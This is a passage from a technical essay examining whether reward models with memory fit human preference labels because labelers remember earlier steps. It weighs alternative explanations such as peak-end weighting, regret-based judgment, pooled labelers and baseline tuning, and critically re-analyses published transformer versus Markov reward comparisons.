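The check can rule out chance only relative to the Markov model that generated the synthetic labels. Suppose the 500 "human" labels came from the Mistake teacher above, and we generate synthetic labels from a Markov reward with the plain logistic formula. The one-step window would gain about 31 nats on the original labels, 28 from the wrong formula and 3 from noise, while few gains on the synthetic labels would exceed 6.3 nats. We would correctly conclude that chance alone did not produce the gain, but it would be a mistake to attribute the gain to memory, because this labeler has none.

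We can sometimes detect such a problem by comparing the two sets of labels. In the original labels, one T is preferred to none 90% of the time, and so are three T's. The best Markov reward under the plain formula gives 73% and 96%, so the synthetic labels show an effect of repetition that the original labels lack. Wilson and Collins recommend this kind of comparison for every winning model, because a model can score well and still fail seriously. In an example they cite, a model that only tends to repeat earlier choices predicts a learner's next choice better than a model that responds to reward. But when simulated on its own, the repeating model can't switch options after the better option changes, which is the main thing the learner does.

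For reward models, useful comparisons between human and synthetic labels include the share of ties, how often labelers agree with themselves on repeated pairs, and how the preference changes with the number and position of rewarding events. Each mismatch suggests a richer Markov model, and the check should be repeated with labels from that model. If the gain from adding memory is still larger on the human labels than on nearly all the synthetic sets, the case for memory is stronger.

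But we can test only the alternatives we have thought of. Wilson and Collins note that any model comparison can only identify the best of the models considered. They also describe successful recovery on simulated data as a best case, since human behaviour is likely to be more complicated than any of the models. If the gain on the human labels is larger than all 200 synthetic gains, then this Markov reward, with this kind of noise, would rarely produce such labels, but a Markov labeler with some other habit might produce them routinely.

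## Causes of apparent history dependence other than overfitting

A model with memory can predict new labels better than a Markov reward even when the labeler's reward for each step ignores the past. To find the source of this advantage, we have to fit a model of each rival explanation to the same labels and check how much adding memory still improves the predictions.

### Details that the labeler sees and the record lacks

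Suppose the record contains only an agent's position in a corridor, 1, 2 or 3, and the labeler gives 1 point for each move to the right. The segment 1-2-3 scores 2 and 3-2-1 scores 0, so the labeler prefers the first segment 88% of the time. Both segments contain the same three positions, so a Markov reward predicts 50%. A reward with a one-step window predicts 88%, because two successive positions show the direction of travel.

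The labeler can see the direction of movement in the video, so they don't need to remember earlier steps. If we add direction to the record and refit, the Markov reward should fit as well as the one-step window. Separate rewards for moving left, moving right and standing still add only 2 parameters, which increases the BIC penalty by 6.2 nats at N = 500, compared with 18.6 nats for the window.

Elapsed time works the same way if the screen shows a clock. The record needs the true time because a segment can start anywhere in a trajectory, and a recurrent network can count only from the start of the segment.

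Adding a variable doesn't show whether labelers rely on memory if the variable itself summarizes the past. If a program records "has the key" from the moment of pickup, the reward model needs no memory to fit any labeler who follows the key rule, whether or not the key stays visible. To test whether labelers remember the key or just see it, we could show one group the original clips and another group the same clips with the key edited out of the agent's hand after the pickup. If both groups value treasure only after a pickup, they remember the key. If only the first group does, they rely on seeing it.

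### Steps that count unequally

According to the peak-end rule, people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last one. The rule goes back to a 1993 experiment by Fredrickson and Kahneman, in which people rated short film clips continuously and then as a whole. The meta-analysis *All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) found a large and robust peak-end effect, stronger than the effects of an experience's duration or beginning.

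Other results are less favourable to the peak-end rule. In *From Experience to Memory* (Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues, 2019), 40 students watched a virtual-reality film of about 14 minutes and rated its episodes. The average rating predicted how the students remembered the film better than the peak and end did. Scharbert et al. (2025) describe the evidence as mixed, since some studies find no effect of peaks or ends after controlling for the average. In their own data on well-being, the effects depended on how they framed the question. *Mental effort and discomfort* (2018) reports that the average, peak and end each explained a separate part of people's ratings of a demanding task.

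The rule probably applies less well to robot clips. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* notes that the classic demonstrations involve strong feelings, such as pain, and that the average was the best predictor for ordinary days. Labelers also answer within seconds, so they have little time to forget what they saw.

Still, one study found direct evidence of recency in judgments of robots. In *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*, Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues showed 53 people six videos of a robot arm collecting furniture parts. Everyone saw the same two successes, two partial successes and two failures, in one of three orders. Afterward, people who saw the failures last rated the robot's overall competence at 2.01 on a seven-point scale, against 2.93 for those who saw them first and 2.88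 for those who saw them in the middle. The average of the ratings people gave immediately after each video was stable across the three orders. Order therefore changed the overall judgment but apparently not the judgments of the parts, which makes this a nearly pure case of unequal weighting. People gave the overall rating after a distracting memory task, so the effect may be weaker when they compare two short clips and answer at once.

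A peak-end labeler can appear to have a reward that depends on history. Suppose the labeler scores a segment by adding its highest reward to its last one, with a treasure (T) worth 1 and everything else 0. The labeler then prefers O-O-T to O-O-O 88% of the time, but T-O-T to T-O-O only 73% of the time. A reward machine fitted to these preferences would give a treasure less reward when it follows an earlier one. Fixed step weights can't fit both preference rates, because the segments in each pair differ only in the same last event, so both pairs must get the same prediction.

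A reward model with memory should therefore be compared with a Markov reward that has separate weights on the sum, the peak and the last step. The scale of the rewards absorbs one of the three weights, so this model has two more parameters than a plain sum. A discount can capture a smoother recency effect with one extra parameter, while a free weight for every step of a ten-step segment adds nine. The weights must depend only on a step's position, unlike those of Kim and colleagues, which could encode the key rule themselves.

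Some pairs can separate the explanations. For example, K-O-T-O and T-O-K-O have the same events and the same last step. A labeler who follows the key rule prefers K-O-T-O 73% of the time. A peak-end labeler is indifferent, and a labeler who values every T at 1 but discounts by 10% per step prefers K-O-T-O 54% of the time.

How the videos are presented also matters. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) showed both videos side by side, looped them indefinitely and set no time limit, in the hope that this would partly reduce the peak-end effect.

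### Scores that are not sums

Suppose a labeler's satisfaction grows with the square root of the number of treasures. The labeler then prefers one treasure to none 73% of the time, but four to three only 57% of the time. A sum of Markov rewards has to predict the same percentage for both comparisons. Random answers cannot explain the difference, because they affect both comparisons equally. A recurrent network can fit it by counting treasures and assigning rewards of 1.00 to the first, 0.41 to the second, 0.32 to the third and 0.27 to the fourth.

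We can test this by fitting the function that turns the total into a score. Here that function needs only one extra parameter, an exponent on the number of treasures, which should be near 0.5. If this model predicts held-out labels as well as the network does, the labels give no reason to prefer the network.

They give no reason to reject it either. Write G(t) for the total reward up to step t and F for the function. Any score F(G(H)) equals, apart from a constant, the sum of

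F(G(t)) − F(G(t−1))

over the steps of the segment. The expression inside the sum is a history-dependent reward, so the two descriptions give every segment the same score and no comparison of segments can separate them. Ratings collected during the clip could help. If people rate the fourth treasure as highly as the first while it is happening, the diminishing returns arise when they form the overall judgment.

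Comparisons can still rule out particular kinds of memory. A model with a one-step window would represent the diminishing returns as a lower reward for consecutive treasures, giving 1 to a T after a different event and 0.41 to a T after a T. It would predict a 64% preference for T-O-T-O over T-T-O-O, but the square-root labeler is indifferent because each segment contains two treasures.

### Judging where the segment leads

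People may also care about what will happen after the segment ends. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure quickly. In one segment the robot takes one step away from the treasure, and in the other it takes two steps toward it. If the reward is −1 per step, the first segment has the higher total reward, but most people would prefer the second. Someone who believes that the grid wraps around, so that leaving on the left brings the robot back on the right, could reasonably prefer the first.

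The best-known human data on this come from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. They taught people to drive a delivery van around a grid, where an ordinary move scored −1, reaching the destination +50 and hitting a sheep −50. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. They then predicted the labels from the reward they had taught, first using total reward and then using regret (how far each move fell short of the best available one), and fitted only a scaling factor for each in tenfold cross-validation.

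| Prediction based on | Held-out loss per comparison |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 nats |
| Total reward | 0.62 nats |
| Regret | 0.57 nats |

Modelling preferences with regret instead of total reward improves the fit by 0.05 nats per comparison, or about 90 nats over the whole data set. Among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people also tended to favour the segment that improved the van's prospects more.

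Regret depends only on the current state and action, so a Markov reward fitted freely to these labels could learn it without any memory. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that this usually happens when people judge by regret and researchers fit a sum of rewards. The fitted function approximates the "optimal advantage", which is regret with the sign reversed.

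With a coarse record, regret can still look like memory. If the record contains positions but no actions, a one-step window can pick out moves toward the treasure, which a Markov reward can't, by adding the value of the current position minus that of the previous one. Over the whole segment, this leaves

S(A) = r(x(1)) + … + r(x(H)) + v(x(H)) − v(x(1))

where v is the value of being in a state. With three events, v adds two parameters. A fair test of one step of memory therefore compares the window with this formula instead of the plain sum. The window then has four extra parameters, and BIC requires a further gain of 12.4 nats at N = 500. Marklund and Van Roy's own score adds the value of the last state without subtracting that of the first, so it is worth fitting the two ends separately when segments start in different places.

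Another test is to change the question while keeping the task the same. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people judge by total reward or by regret. They displayed the relevant quantity, trained people to use it, or reworded the question. Each method worked for at least one of the two criteria, but rewording had significant effects only in some settings, and trained people followed neither criterion on a new task. If the advantage of a model with memory changes with the wording, at least part of it comes from how people answer rather than from the reward they have in mind.

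### Several labelers treated as one

Suppose labeler A values a treasure at 1, labeler B doesn't care about treasure, and neither cares about keys. By chance, A judges the segments with a key and B judges those without. The pooled labels favour K-O-T over K-O-O 73% of the time and show no preference between O-O-T and O-O-O. The key rule produces the same preferences, so a two-state machine will predict new labels collected under the same arrangement, although neither labeler follows the rule. Such a split could easily occur if each person labels clips from a different stage of the agent's training.

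Assigning clips at random removes this problem, but pooling annotators with different preferences can still create apparent history dependence. Suppose A values every T at 3, B is still indifferent, and each judges half of every kind of comparison. Together they prefer one T to none 73% of the time and three T's in a row to none 75% of the time. A Markov reward can't fit both rates, but a one-step window can, by giving 0.98 to a T after another event and 0.06 to a T after a T. With equal numbers of both comparisons, the window gains about 9 nats at N = 500 and 35 nats at N = 2,000. BIC's threshold at N = 2,000 is 22.8 nats, so it would usually select the window even though neither annotator's preferences depend on history.

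Fitting a separate Markov reward to each labeler adds only two parameters here. With many labelers and few labels from each, we could fit one shared reward and penalise each labeler's departure from it.

How much tastes differ depends on the task. For *BOT-Scale* (2026), eight people rated 800 videos of robots handling objects, and the correlation for single raters was 0.82. But 63% of the videos showed successes and the rest failures, and people can agree that a success is better than a failure while disagreeing about two similar successes. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) studied 876 occasions on which 120 people stopped a robot arm and corrected its movement. Most of its models predicted the behaviour of new people about as well as that of people in the training data. Pooling data from different people therefore seems reasonably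 safe for that task, though a test that finds no significant difference can miss a small one.

### What the labeler saw before the query

Labelers answer many queries in a row, and an earlier query can affect a later answer. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025), people rated two robots one after the other, giving the first an average of 3.86 and the second 3.35. They also rated the cute robot as cuter, and the ordinary robot as less cute, when they saw it second, which suggests that they used the first robot as a baseline. The ratings varied widely between people, so these differences are only suggestive.

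A general shift in mood cancels when it changes both segments' scores by the same amount, but a change in taste still affects the comparison. Suppose a labeler ignores treasure at first and learns to value it later, while the agent learns to pick up keys over the same period. Late segments then contain both keys and treasures the labeler values, and a model that isn't given the time of each answer will attribute the change in the treasure's value to the key. This is the same problem as in the example of labelers A and B, with one person at two times instead of two people.

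Randomising the order of the queries breaks the connection between keys and time. If the labels already exist, we can let the Markov reward change with the query number, or add the previous query's answer and segments as inputs. When a query shows its two segments one after the other, the model also needs a constant term for the segment shown first. Repeating some queries late in the session shows directly whether the labeler has changed.

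### Shuffling the steps

An unweighted Markov sum stays the same when we rearrange a segment's steps. That makes it possible to check whether a memory model's advantage depends on order:

1. Fit the Markov reward and the memory model to the original segments and record the difference in held-out log-likelihood.
2. Put the steps of every segment in random order, keeping each state with its action and leaving the labels alone.
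3. Refit the memory model to the shuffled training segments, with fresh tuning and every memory size on the list.
4. Score it on the shuffled held-out segments. The Markov reward needs no refitting, because its predictions don't change.
5. Repeat with several random orders and average the results.

If the memory model keeps its advantage after refitting on shuffled segments, it does not need order to achieve that advantage. Refitting is essential, since a network trained on normal segments may do badly on shuffled ones simply because they are unfamiliar.

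| Source of the advantage | What shuffling does to it |
|---|---|
| Direction of travel | Removes it, because neighbouring positions no longer follow each other |
| Extra weight on late steps, or the value of the final state | Removes most of it, because any step may now come last |
| Peaks, or a nonlinear function of the total | Leaves it, because neither depends on order |
| Pooled labelers, or tastes that change between queries | Usually leaves it, because the events still indicate who answered or when |
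| The labeler's memory for the order of events | Depends on the segments in the data |

The last row shows the test's main weakness. Suppose a labeler follows the key rule, and half the comparisons are K-O-T against K-O-O while the other half are T-O-K against O-O-K. The gain from memory is about 0.03 nats per comparison. After shuffling, both kinds of comparison contain the same events, and the gain is zero, as it should be. If the second half is instead O-O-T against O-O-O, the original gain is again about 0.03 nats, but shuffling removes none of it, because the presence of a K still distinguishes the two kinds of comparison. The labeler and the rule are the same in both cases, but the second data set never shows a treasure before a key.

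Losing the advantage doesn't establish that the reward has memory either, as the first two rows of the table show. Partial shuffles can narrow the possibilities. If the advantage remains when we fix the last step and shuffle the rest, it probably comes from the ending. If it remains when we keep consecutive steps in pairs and shuffle the pairs, a short-range cue such as direction may be enough to explain it.

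In a related experiment, Wang and Fitzgerald's models assigned a value to each moment of the robot's movement and used up to ten seconds of these values to forecast when the person would intervene. Shuffling the values significantly worsened the forecasts of five of the six models. This shows that the timing of the values carries information about interventions, but we can conclude little from it about memory in the values themselves, because shuffling also hides which value is the latest, and that alone would make forecasting harder. They also compared two assumptions about how the value changes before an intervention. Assuming a steady decline gave an average error of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.11 seconds for a rise to a peak followed by a drop, which was based on the peak-end rule.

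### When the cause matters

The cause often doesn't matter for predicting more labels of the same kind. A two-state machine that fits two labelers' judgments as if they came from one person with a key rule will still predict well as long as the same people judge the same kinds of clips.

Training an agent changes the situations that the reward has to score correctly. Suppose labelers can see the key in the agent's hand, but the fitted machine only tracks whether the agent picked it up earlier. If an episode starts with the key already in hand, the machine is in its "no key" state and gives no reward for the treasure, while the labelers would approve. The machine fitted to the pooled comparisons from labelers A and B makes the agent fetch a key before every treasure, which neither labeler asked for.

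Recency is a danger when episodes are longer than the labeled clips. If a recurrent network imitates the emphasis on the end of a 50-step clip by counting steps, the labels don't constrain the reward it outputs at step 500. A Markov reward with explicit step weights avoids this, because we can drop the weights before training the agent.

Dropping the function is riskier when the score is not a sum. If a labeler wants at least one treasure and doesn't care about more, the Markov reward inside the function still rewards every treasure, and an agent trained on it will keep collecting them. A machine that rewards only the first treasure is closer to what the labeler wants, even if the labeler's view of each step has no memory. However, the clips don't show whether one treasure is enough for a whole episode or only for a clip.

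A reward model that has learned regret can be harmless. Knox and colleagues (2023) prove that using the exact optimal advantage as a reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Fitting errors can change that behaviour, for example by giving a loop of moves a positive total reward that the agent can collect repeatedly. The advantage also depends on the labelers' beliefs about the environment. Marklund and Van Roy show that fitting rewards together with a value for the last state can recover the right reward even when those beliefs are wrong.

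Claims about human judgment need the most care, because the same labels can support very different accounts of the person. In the delivery-van data, for example, the researchers had taught everyone a reward without memory, yet the labels departed from the sum of that reward by far more than chance would explain.

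## What fitted human comparison data show

In the best-known experiment supporting memory in reward models, Kim and colleagues got much better agents by training them on a transformer's rewards than on a Markov network's. Other researchers have since refitted both kinds of model, some to the same labels and some to new ones, and the transformer's lead has mostly shrunk or disappeared. Nearly all of these results are scores of agents trained on the fitted rewards, so they are only indirect evidence of how people judge.

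### The transformer study

Kim and colleagues used twelve tasks in three simulated domains. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot walks through a maze to a goal. In the locomotion tasks, a one-legged hopper or a two-legged walker moves forward. In the manipulation tasks, a robot arm lifts a cube or puts a can in a bin. The researchers added rewards from the fitted model to fixed sets of recorded trajectories, then trained agents on them with implicit Q-learning (IQL), a standard algorithm for recorded data.

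The researchers labeled the comparisons themselves, using three-second clips of 100 steps. They collected 100 comparisons for each medium maze, 1,000 for each large one, and 100 or 500 for each of the other tasks. They argue that experts give cleaner labels than a crowd would, which is reasonable, but these labelers also knew what the experiment was about.

The labelers worked from written instructions. In the mazes, an ant that had fallen or was heading away from the goal was to be ranked lower, even if it was closer to the goal, and close cases were to be decided by the distance it had moved. A list of priorities like this is not a sum of rewards, so some of what a flexible model learns from these labels may come from the instructions.

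Kim and colleagues report that labeling took at most ten minutes for most tasks, including some with 500 comparisons. That would leave an average of at most 1.2 seconds for each pair of three-second clips, too little to watch all of them to the end. They also report one to two hours for some tasks with only 100 comparisons, so the figures may have been mixed up.

The table gives average scores over eight training runs. For the mazes and locomotion, a random agent scores 0 and an expert scores 100. For manipulation, the score is the percentage of successes.

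| Domain (four tasks each) | Markov network | LSTM | Transformer | Task's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Locomotion | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Manipulation | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The transformer's lead of 29 points over the Markov network in the mazes is about twelve times its standard error, so variation between runs can't explain it. But all eight runs for a task used the same labels, so the standard error doesn't reflect how the result might change with another 100 comparisons or another labeler.

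The LSTM results count against the view that memory is what matters. The LSTM was the CSC network of Early and colleagues, adapted to comparisons. If the Markov network failed in the mazes because the labelers remembered earlier steps, the LSTM should have recovered much of the loss. It gained only 4 points there and lost 4 in manipulation. Perhaps it was harder to train. It also lacked the transformer's weights on steps. No model combined those weights with a Markov reward, so we can't tell how much they contributed.

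The models differed in other ways too. Kim and colleagues trained the transformer with dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network), a penalty on large weights and a learning rate that changed on a schedule. They mention none of these when describing the Markov network. With 100 labels, these precautions against overfitting could easily matter more than memory.

As a second check, the researchers watched pairs of trajectories from the trained maze agents, without knowing which reward model each agent had been trained with. They preferred the agents trained with the transformer. This confirms that those agents behaved better, but it doesn't show why.

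### The double backflip

One demonstration does depend on memory almost by definition. Kim and colleagues taught the hopper to do two backflips in each jump, using 300 comparisons collected in three rounds while the agent practised. The reward has to reflect how many rotations the hopper has completed, which a single moment in mid-air doesn't show. The agent learned the double backflip with the transformer reward but not with a Markov reward.

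This is good evidence that memory can be useful when people want something the recorded state doesn't capture. It is weaker evidence about how often that happens, because the researchers chose the behaviour for this property. They also don't report a success rate or how much they tuned the Markov reward.

*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) used 200 comparisons to train a simulated walker to do repeated front flips. It took its settings from an earlier method that uses a Markov reward, so it probably used one too. Flipping indefinitely doesn't require counting the flips, though stopping after two would.

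### The same models on labels without memory

Kim and colleagues also ran their twelve tasks with labels from a program that always preferred the segment with the higher total task reward. The task reward is Markov. The table compares the transformer's lead over the Markov network on human labels with its lead on the program's labels.

| Domain | Lead on human labels | Lead on scripted labels | Difference |
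|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 29.2 | 24.0 | 5.2 |
| Locomotion | 21.3 | 0.5 | 20.8 |
| Manipulation | 1.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

In the mazes, the transformer keeps 24 points of its 29-point lead over the Markov network when the rule behind the labels needs no memory. The largest gap is in one of the medium mazes, where the Markov network scored 4 and the transformer scored 68, the same as an agent trained on the task's own reward. A Markov network can represent this rule, so it must have scored 4 either because it didn't learn the rule from 100 labels or because the reward it learned didn't produce good behaviour.

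It is not entirely clear how the program compared clips in the mazes. The task reward there is zero except near the goal, so most pairs of clips should tie. The paper doesn't explain how the program settled ties, and in one example it says the program favoured the ant closer to the goal, which the task reward alone wouldn't do. But the task reward and the distance to the goal are both computed from one state at a time, so neither puts memory into the labels.

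Kim and colleagues suggest that the transformer uses history to produce a better-shaped reward, one that guides the agent along the way instead of rewarding it only at the end. They also point out that their model can learn a Markov reward by ignoring the history in its inputs. These explanations don't fit together well, because a reward that uses history for shaping doesn't ignore it. The second also describes only what the model can represent. Testing whether the fitted model ignored history would require changing the earlier steps and checking whether the reward for the current step changed.

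The locomotion results look more like what a labeler's memory would produce, since the lead is large on human labels and almost zero on scripted ones. However, 18 of the lead's 21 points come from a single task, hopper-medium-replay, whose data come from a partly trained hopper. The Markov network scored 11.6 on that task, with a standard deviation of 30 across runs. Human labels also contain some random errors and scripted labels contain none, so comparing the two columns does not separate the effect of memory from the effect of noise. A Markov network that handles noisy labels poorly would give the same pattern.

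### A better-tuned Markov baseline

Hejna and Sadigh refitted the Markov network to the same human labels for the eight locomotion and manipulation tasks. They kept its size, two layers of 256 units, but tuned its training more carefully. They also augmented the data by repeatedly taking a random 64-step stretch from each pair of 100-step segments, at the same position in both, and keeping the original label.

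| Reward | Trained by | Average over eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Markov reward on random features | Hejna and Sadigh | 63.4 |
| Markov network | Kim and colleagues | 67.6 |
| LSTM | Kim and colleagues | 69.8 |
| Transformer | Kim and colleagues | 79.2 |
| Task's own reward | Kim and colleagues | 81.5 |
| Markov network, retuned | Hejna and Sadigh | 83.7 |

The retuned Markov network beat the transformer on five of the eight tasks. Its average lead was 4.6 points, with a standard error of about 2.7 from variation between runs, which is too uncertain to conclude that the Markov reward is better. But the transformer had led the original Markov network by 11.6 points, and retuning eliminated that lead without any change to the labels.

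The original Markov network seems to have been a weak baseline. The reward in the first row of the table, a weighted sum of random combinations of the state and action, came within about 4 points of it.

Hejna and Sadigh credit the improvement to both tuning and augmentation. They didn't test the two separately on the Markov network, but they removed augmentation from a related method of their own on four of the tasks, which lowered scores by between 1 and 5 points. On hopper-medium-replay, the retuned Markov network scored 70.2, compared with 11.6 for the original. Tuning and luck probably account for most of a gain that large. The retuned network's standard deviation on this task was 35 over five runs, so luck may have substantially affected both scores.

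They consider this kind of augmentation unsuitable for rewards with memory, presumably because a random stretch may leave out history that the reward depends on. If so, the Markov assumption lets researchers get more training examples from each label, a practical benefit unrelated to how people judge.

The reward networks also differ greatly in size. Hejna and Sadigh list the total parameter count for each method. One of their methods has no reward network, and subtracting its count from the others leaves about 70,000 parameters for the Markov reward, 230,000 for the LSTM and 2.7 million for the transformer. All three have far more parameters than labels, so AIC and BIC don't help choose among them.

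In their comparison, Hejna and Sadigh took the transformer's scores from the original paper, so only the other side received extra tuning. They also left out the mazes, where the transformer's lead had been largest.

### New labels from a crowd

Yuan and colleagues collected new labels that cover the mazes. They paid about 100 people, none with experience in robotics or reinforcement learning, to compare clips from a wide range of tasks. Each person saw five examples that experts had labeled and explained. They also mixed in comparisons with known expert answers and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold. In a test on a driving task, labels collected this way agreed with the experts' 98% of the time. The filtering probably improved the data, but it may also have removed labels from people who judged in unusual ways, including any whose memory of a clip affected their judgments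 differently.

Four of their mazes are the same tasks as in the transformer study, in the same version and with the same learning algorithm.

| Average over the four mazes, IQL | Markov network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels, Kim and colleagues | 20.2 | 49.4 |
| Human labels, Yuan and colleagues | 51.7 | 51.1 |
| Scripted labels, Kim and colleagues | 26.4 | 50.5 |
| Scripted labels, Yuan and colleagues | 57.5 | 52.7 |

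The transformer scores about 50 in every row. The Markov network's score more than doubles from one study to the other, reaching the transformer's level.

The Markov network's improvement between the two studies is more likely to come from the number of comparisons, the choice of segments and the way the researchers built the network than from the change in human labelers. The new labelers might have relied less on memory, but the Markov network improves just as much on scripted labels, which both studies derive from the task's reward. Yuan and colleagues averaged three Markov networks, each with three layers and a bounded output, while the earlier study used a single two-layer network. They used only one transformer, so their design may have favoured the Markov networks.

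### Crowd labels minus scripted labels

Yuan and colleagues tested both reward models on both kinds of label with three learning algorithms. Two of these are conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers its estimates for actions rare in the recorded data, and TD3BC, which adds a term for imitating the recorded actions. Besides mazes and locomotion, they used Adroit, a set of tasks in which a simulated hand twirls a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail.

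The scripted labels again serve as a control. Subtracting the transformer's lead on scripted labels from its lead on crowd labels removes any advantage it has on both, such as a better-shaped reward. The approximate standard errors below come from the spread over three runs.

| Algorithm | Domain | Transformer's lead, crowd | Transformer's lead, scripted | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
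| IQL | Locomotion (9 tasks) | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 | 2.4 |
| IQL | AntMaze (6) | 0.2 | −1.4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| IQL | Adroit (9) | 4.8 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| CQL | Locomotion | 5.5 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| CQL | AntMaze | 13.1 | 16.3 | −3.2 | 4.5 |
| CQL | Adroit | 2.0 | −0.8 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| TD3BC | Locomotion | 19.9 | −11.6 | 31.5 | 6.1 |
| TD3BC | AntMaze | 1.7 | −6.8 | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| TD3BC | Adroit | 3.7 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 2.8 |

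(The differences come from unrounded leads, and the averages from the individual task scores, because a few of the averages printed in the paper don't match their rows.)

In the AntMaze row for CQL, the model with memory leads by 13 points on crowd labels and by 16 points on scripted labels. The scripted-label control is needed because the crowd-label lead alone could be mistaken for evidence that people judge maze clips by their history.

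Seven of the nine differences are positive, as we would expect if labelers' memory had a small effect. But nine fair coin tosses would also give seven or more heads about 9% of the time, and the nine differences aren't independent, since the three algorithms share the same labels.

The 31.5-point difference for locomotion under TD3BC is too large to attribute to variation between runs. But the same people labeled the data in all three locomotion rows, and their memory can't be worth 31.5 points under one algorithm and −0.9 under another. The Markov network averages 74.9 on scripted labels and 51.9 on crowd labels under TD3BC, but 73.8 and 73.3 under IQL. IQL could therefore learn from the Markov rewards fitted to crowd labels. Under TD3BC, the scores on one walker task had a standard deviation of 59 points over three runs, which suggests that at least one run failed completely.

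The other difference that stands out, 8.4 points for the mazes under TD3BC, comes almost entirely from one small maze. In the four larger mazes, TD3BC scored no higher than 4 points with either reward model.

Yuan and colleagues read their crowd results differently. They conclude that the transformer is more stable and better on average, and suggest that it captures key events in a way that is closer to human judgment. The conclusion fairly summarizes performance on crowd labels across all three algorithms. Testing the suggestion about human judgment requires the scripted labels as a control, and with IQL, the algorithm they found most reliable, that comparison shows no clear difference.

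### Judging a step by what comes after it

*Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that people label a clip after seeing all of it, so their view of an early step may depend on what happened later. Its reward for a step therefore depends on the current state and action and on the next k steps, but not on earlier ones. A network first compresses those k steps into a short list of numbers. To train the agent, the researchers average the reward over many likely futures predicted by the network, which gives an ordinary Markov reward.

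One study refitted the Markov network and the transformer to the original human labels for the four locomotion tasks. Together with the other studies, it provides several comparisons of these two reward models, all using IQL.

| Study | Labels | Markov network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Their own | 62.4 | 83.7 |
| Hejna and Sadigh | Same | 87.8 | not refitted |
| *Hindsight Preference Learning* | Same | 77.7 | 80.6 |
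| Yuan and colleagues | Crowd | 89.5 | 74.9 |

On the original labels, the transformer's lead falls from 21 points to 3, with a standard error of about 5. On the crowd labels, the Markov network leads by almost 15 points. Most of that lead again comes from hopper-medium-replay, where the Markov network scored 87.1 and the transformer 22.7.

The model that looks ahead averaged 90.0 on these tasks, more than either of the others. On a task where a simulated hand twirls a pen, it scored 71, compared with 14 for the Markov network and 11 for the transformer. So the largest improvement in this study came from a model with no memory of the past. If agents' scores were evidence about labelers, we would have to conclude that people judge each step by its future.

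The labels can't be used to tell whether a reward should look ahead or rely on memory. When k covers the whole segment, a reward that looks ahead can put a segment's entire score on its first step, and a reward with full memory can put it on the last, so either kind can match any way of scoring whole segments. In the key example, giving 1 to each T that comes after a K produces the same total for every segment as giving each K the number of T's between it and the next K.

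However, the two versions would train different agents. Averaged over possible futures, the second version gives reward for picking up keys and none for reaching the treasure.

### Why policy scores are weak evidence about labelers

The scores in these tables measure how well an agent does by the task's own reward, not how well the reward model predicts labels. Kim and colleagues found that their own labels often disagreed with the scripted ones, partly because a person marks down an ant that has flipped over and the task's reward doesn't. A model that reproduced their judgments perfectly would therefore differ from the task's reward, and an agent trained on it could score lower than one trained on a less accurate model.

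Even training an agent on the correct reward doesn't guarantee a good score. One task Yuan and colleagues tested uses recordings of an expert twirling a pen. They trained agents on the task's own reward and on a Markov reward fitted to scripted labels, which can at best approximate the task's own reward.

| Algorithm | Task's own reward | Markov reward fitted to scripted labels |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | 128.1 | 132.9 |
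| CQL | −1.4 | 138.3 |
| TD3BC | 122.5 | 14.4 |

The approximate reward appears much better than the reward it approximates with CQL, and much worse with TD3BC. Differences this large must come from how each algorithm responds to the scale and shape of the rewards. *Hindsight Preference Learning* similarly reports that design choices such as how to normalise the fitted rewards can change the results significantly, even though normalising doesn't change the ranking of equally long segments.

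Two rewards can also give the same label to every comparison and still differ at individual steps. In an example from the same paper, a gamble leads to a good state 10% of the time and a bad state otherwise, while a safe action leads to a neutral state. Suppose one reward gives 0 for gambling, 1 for the good state and −1 for the bad state, and another gives 1 for gambling, 0 for the good state and −2 for the bad state. Both give 0 for everything else. Each outcome has the same total under both rewards, so comparisons of complete segments can't distinguish them, and an agent that planned perfectly would avoid the gamble under either.

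An algorithm that learns imperfectly from recorded data may do better with the first, because the second rewards the gamble immediately. In the paper's experiment, the researchers fitted a Markov reward 500 times to four such comparisons. Every fit predicted all the labels correctly, but almost half gave the gamble a higher value than the safe action.

Results also vary with which comparisons happen to be chosen. Hejna and Sadigh fitted a Markov network to scripted labels for a task in which a robot arm slides a plate. The success rate was 57% with 1,000 comparisons, 24% with 2,000 and 55% with 4,000. They explain that they drew the pairs at random, so some sets may be easier to learn from. Yuan and colleagues saw an effect of similar size with human labels. On hopper-medium-replay, 100 randomly chosen comparisons gave a score of 43, while 100 comparisons on which several fitted models disagreed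 gave 63.

A reward with memory creates a further mismatch, because the agents in these studies chose their actions from the current state alone. An agent rewarded for treasure only after finding a key could not have known whether it had the key. Kim and colleagues tried giving the agent the previous step's reward as a form of history. This should have helped if the fitted reward depended on history in a way that mattered for acting well, but the transformer's average fell from 49 to 38 in the mazes and from 84 to 77 in locomotion. The researchers suspect that the learning algorithm's settings suited agents without memory, which is plausible, but these studies include no other test of whether an agent could use the history.

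### Nobody has measured how often the memory is false

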